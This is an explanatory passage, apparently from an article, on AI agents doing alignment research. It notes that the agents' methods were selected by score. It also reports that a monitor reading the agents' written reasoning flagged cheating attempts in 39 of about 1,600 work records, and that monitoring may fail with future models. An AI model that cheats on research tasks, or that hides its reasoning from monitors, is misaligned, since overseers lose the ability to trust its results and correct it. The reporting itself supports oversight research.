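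The agents are still not imitations of researchers in Christiano's sense. Their training and reading gave them ideas like those of human researchers, but Chen and colleagues selected the methods by score, so a method that no person would have thought of would have counted just as much. Neither study compared the agents' behavior with how a careful researcher would have behaved, although the safety argument for a copycat depends on the two being similar.

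Anthropic relied on monitoring instead. It found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%, and none of the methods the study reported came from those attempts. At that rate, a team that tries 150 methods would attempt to cheat about four times. The monitor could read the agents' written reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal what it is doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that it might not do so with future models.
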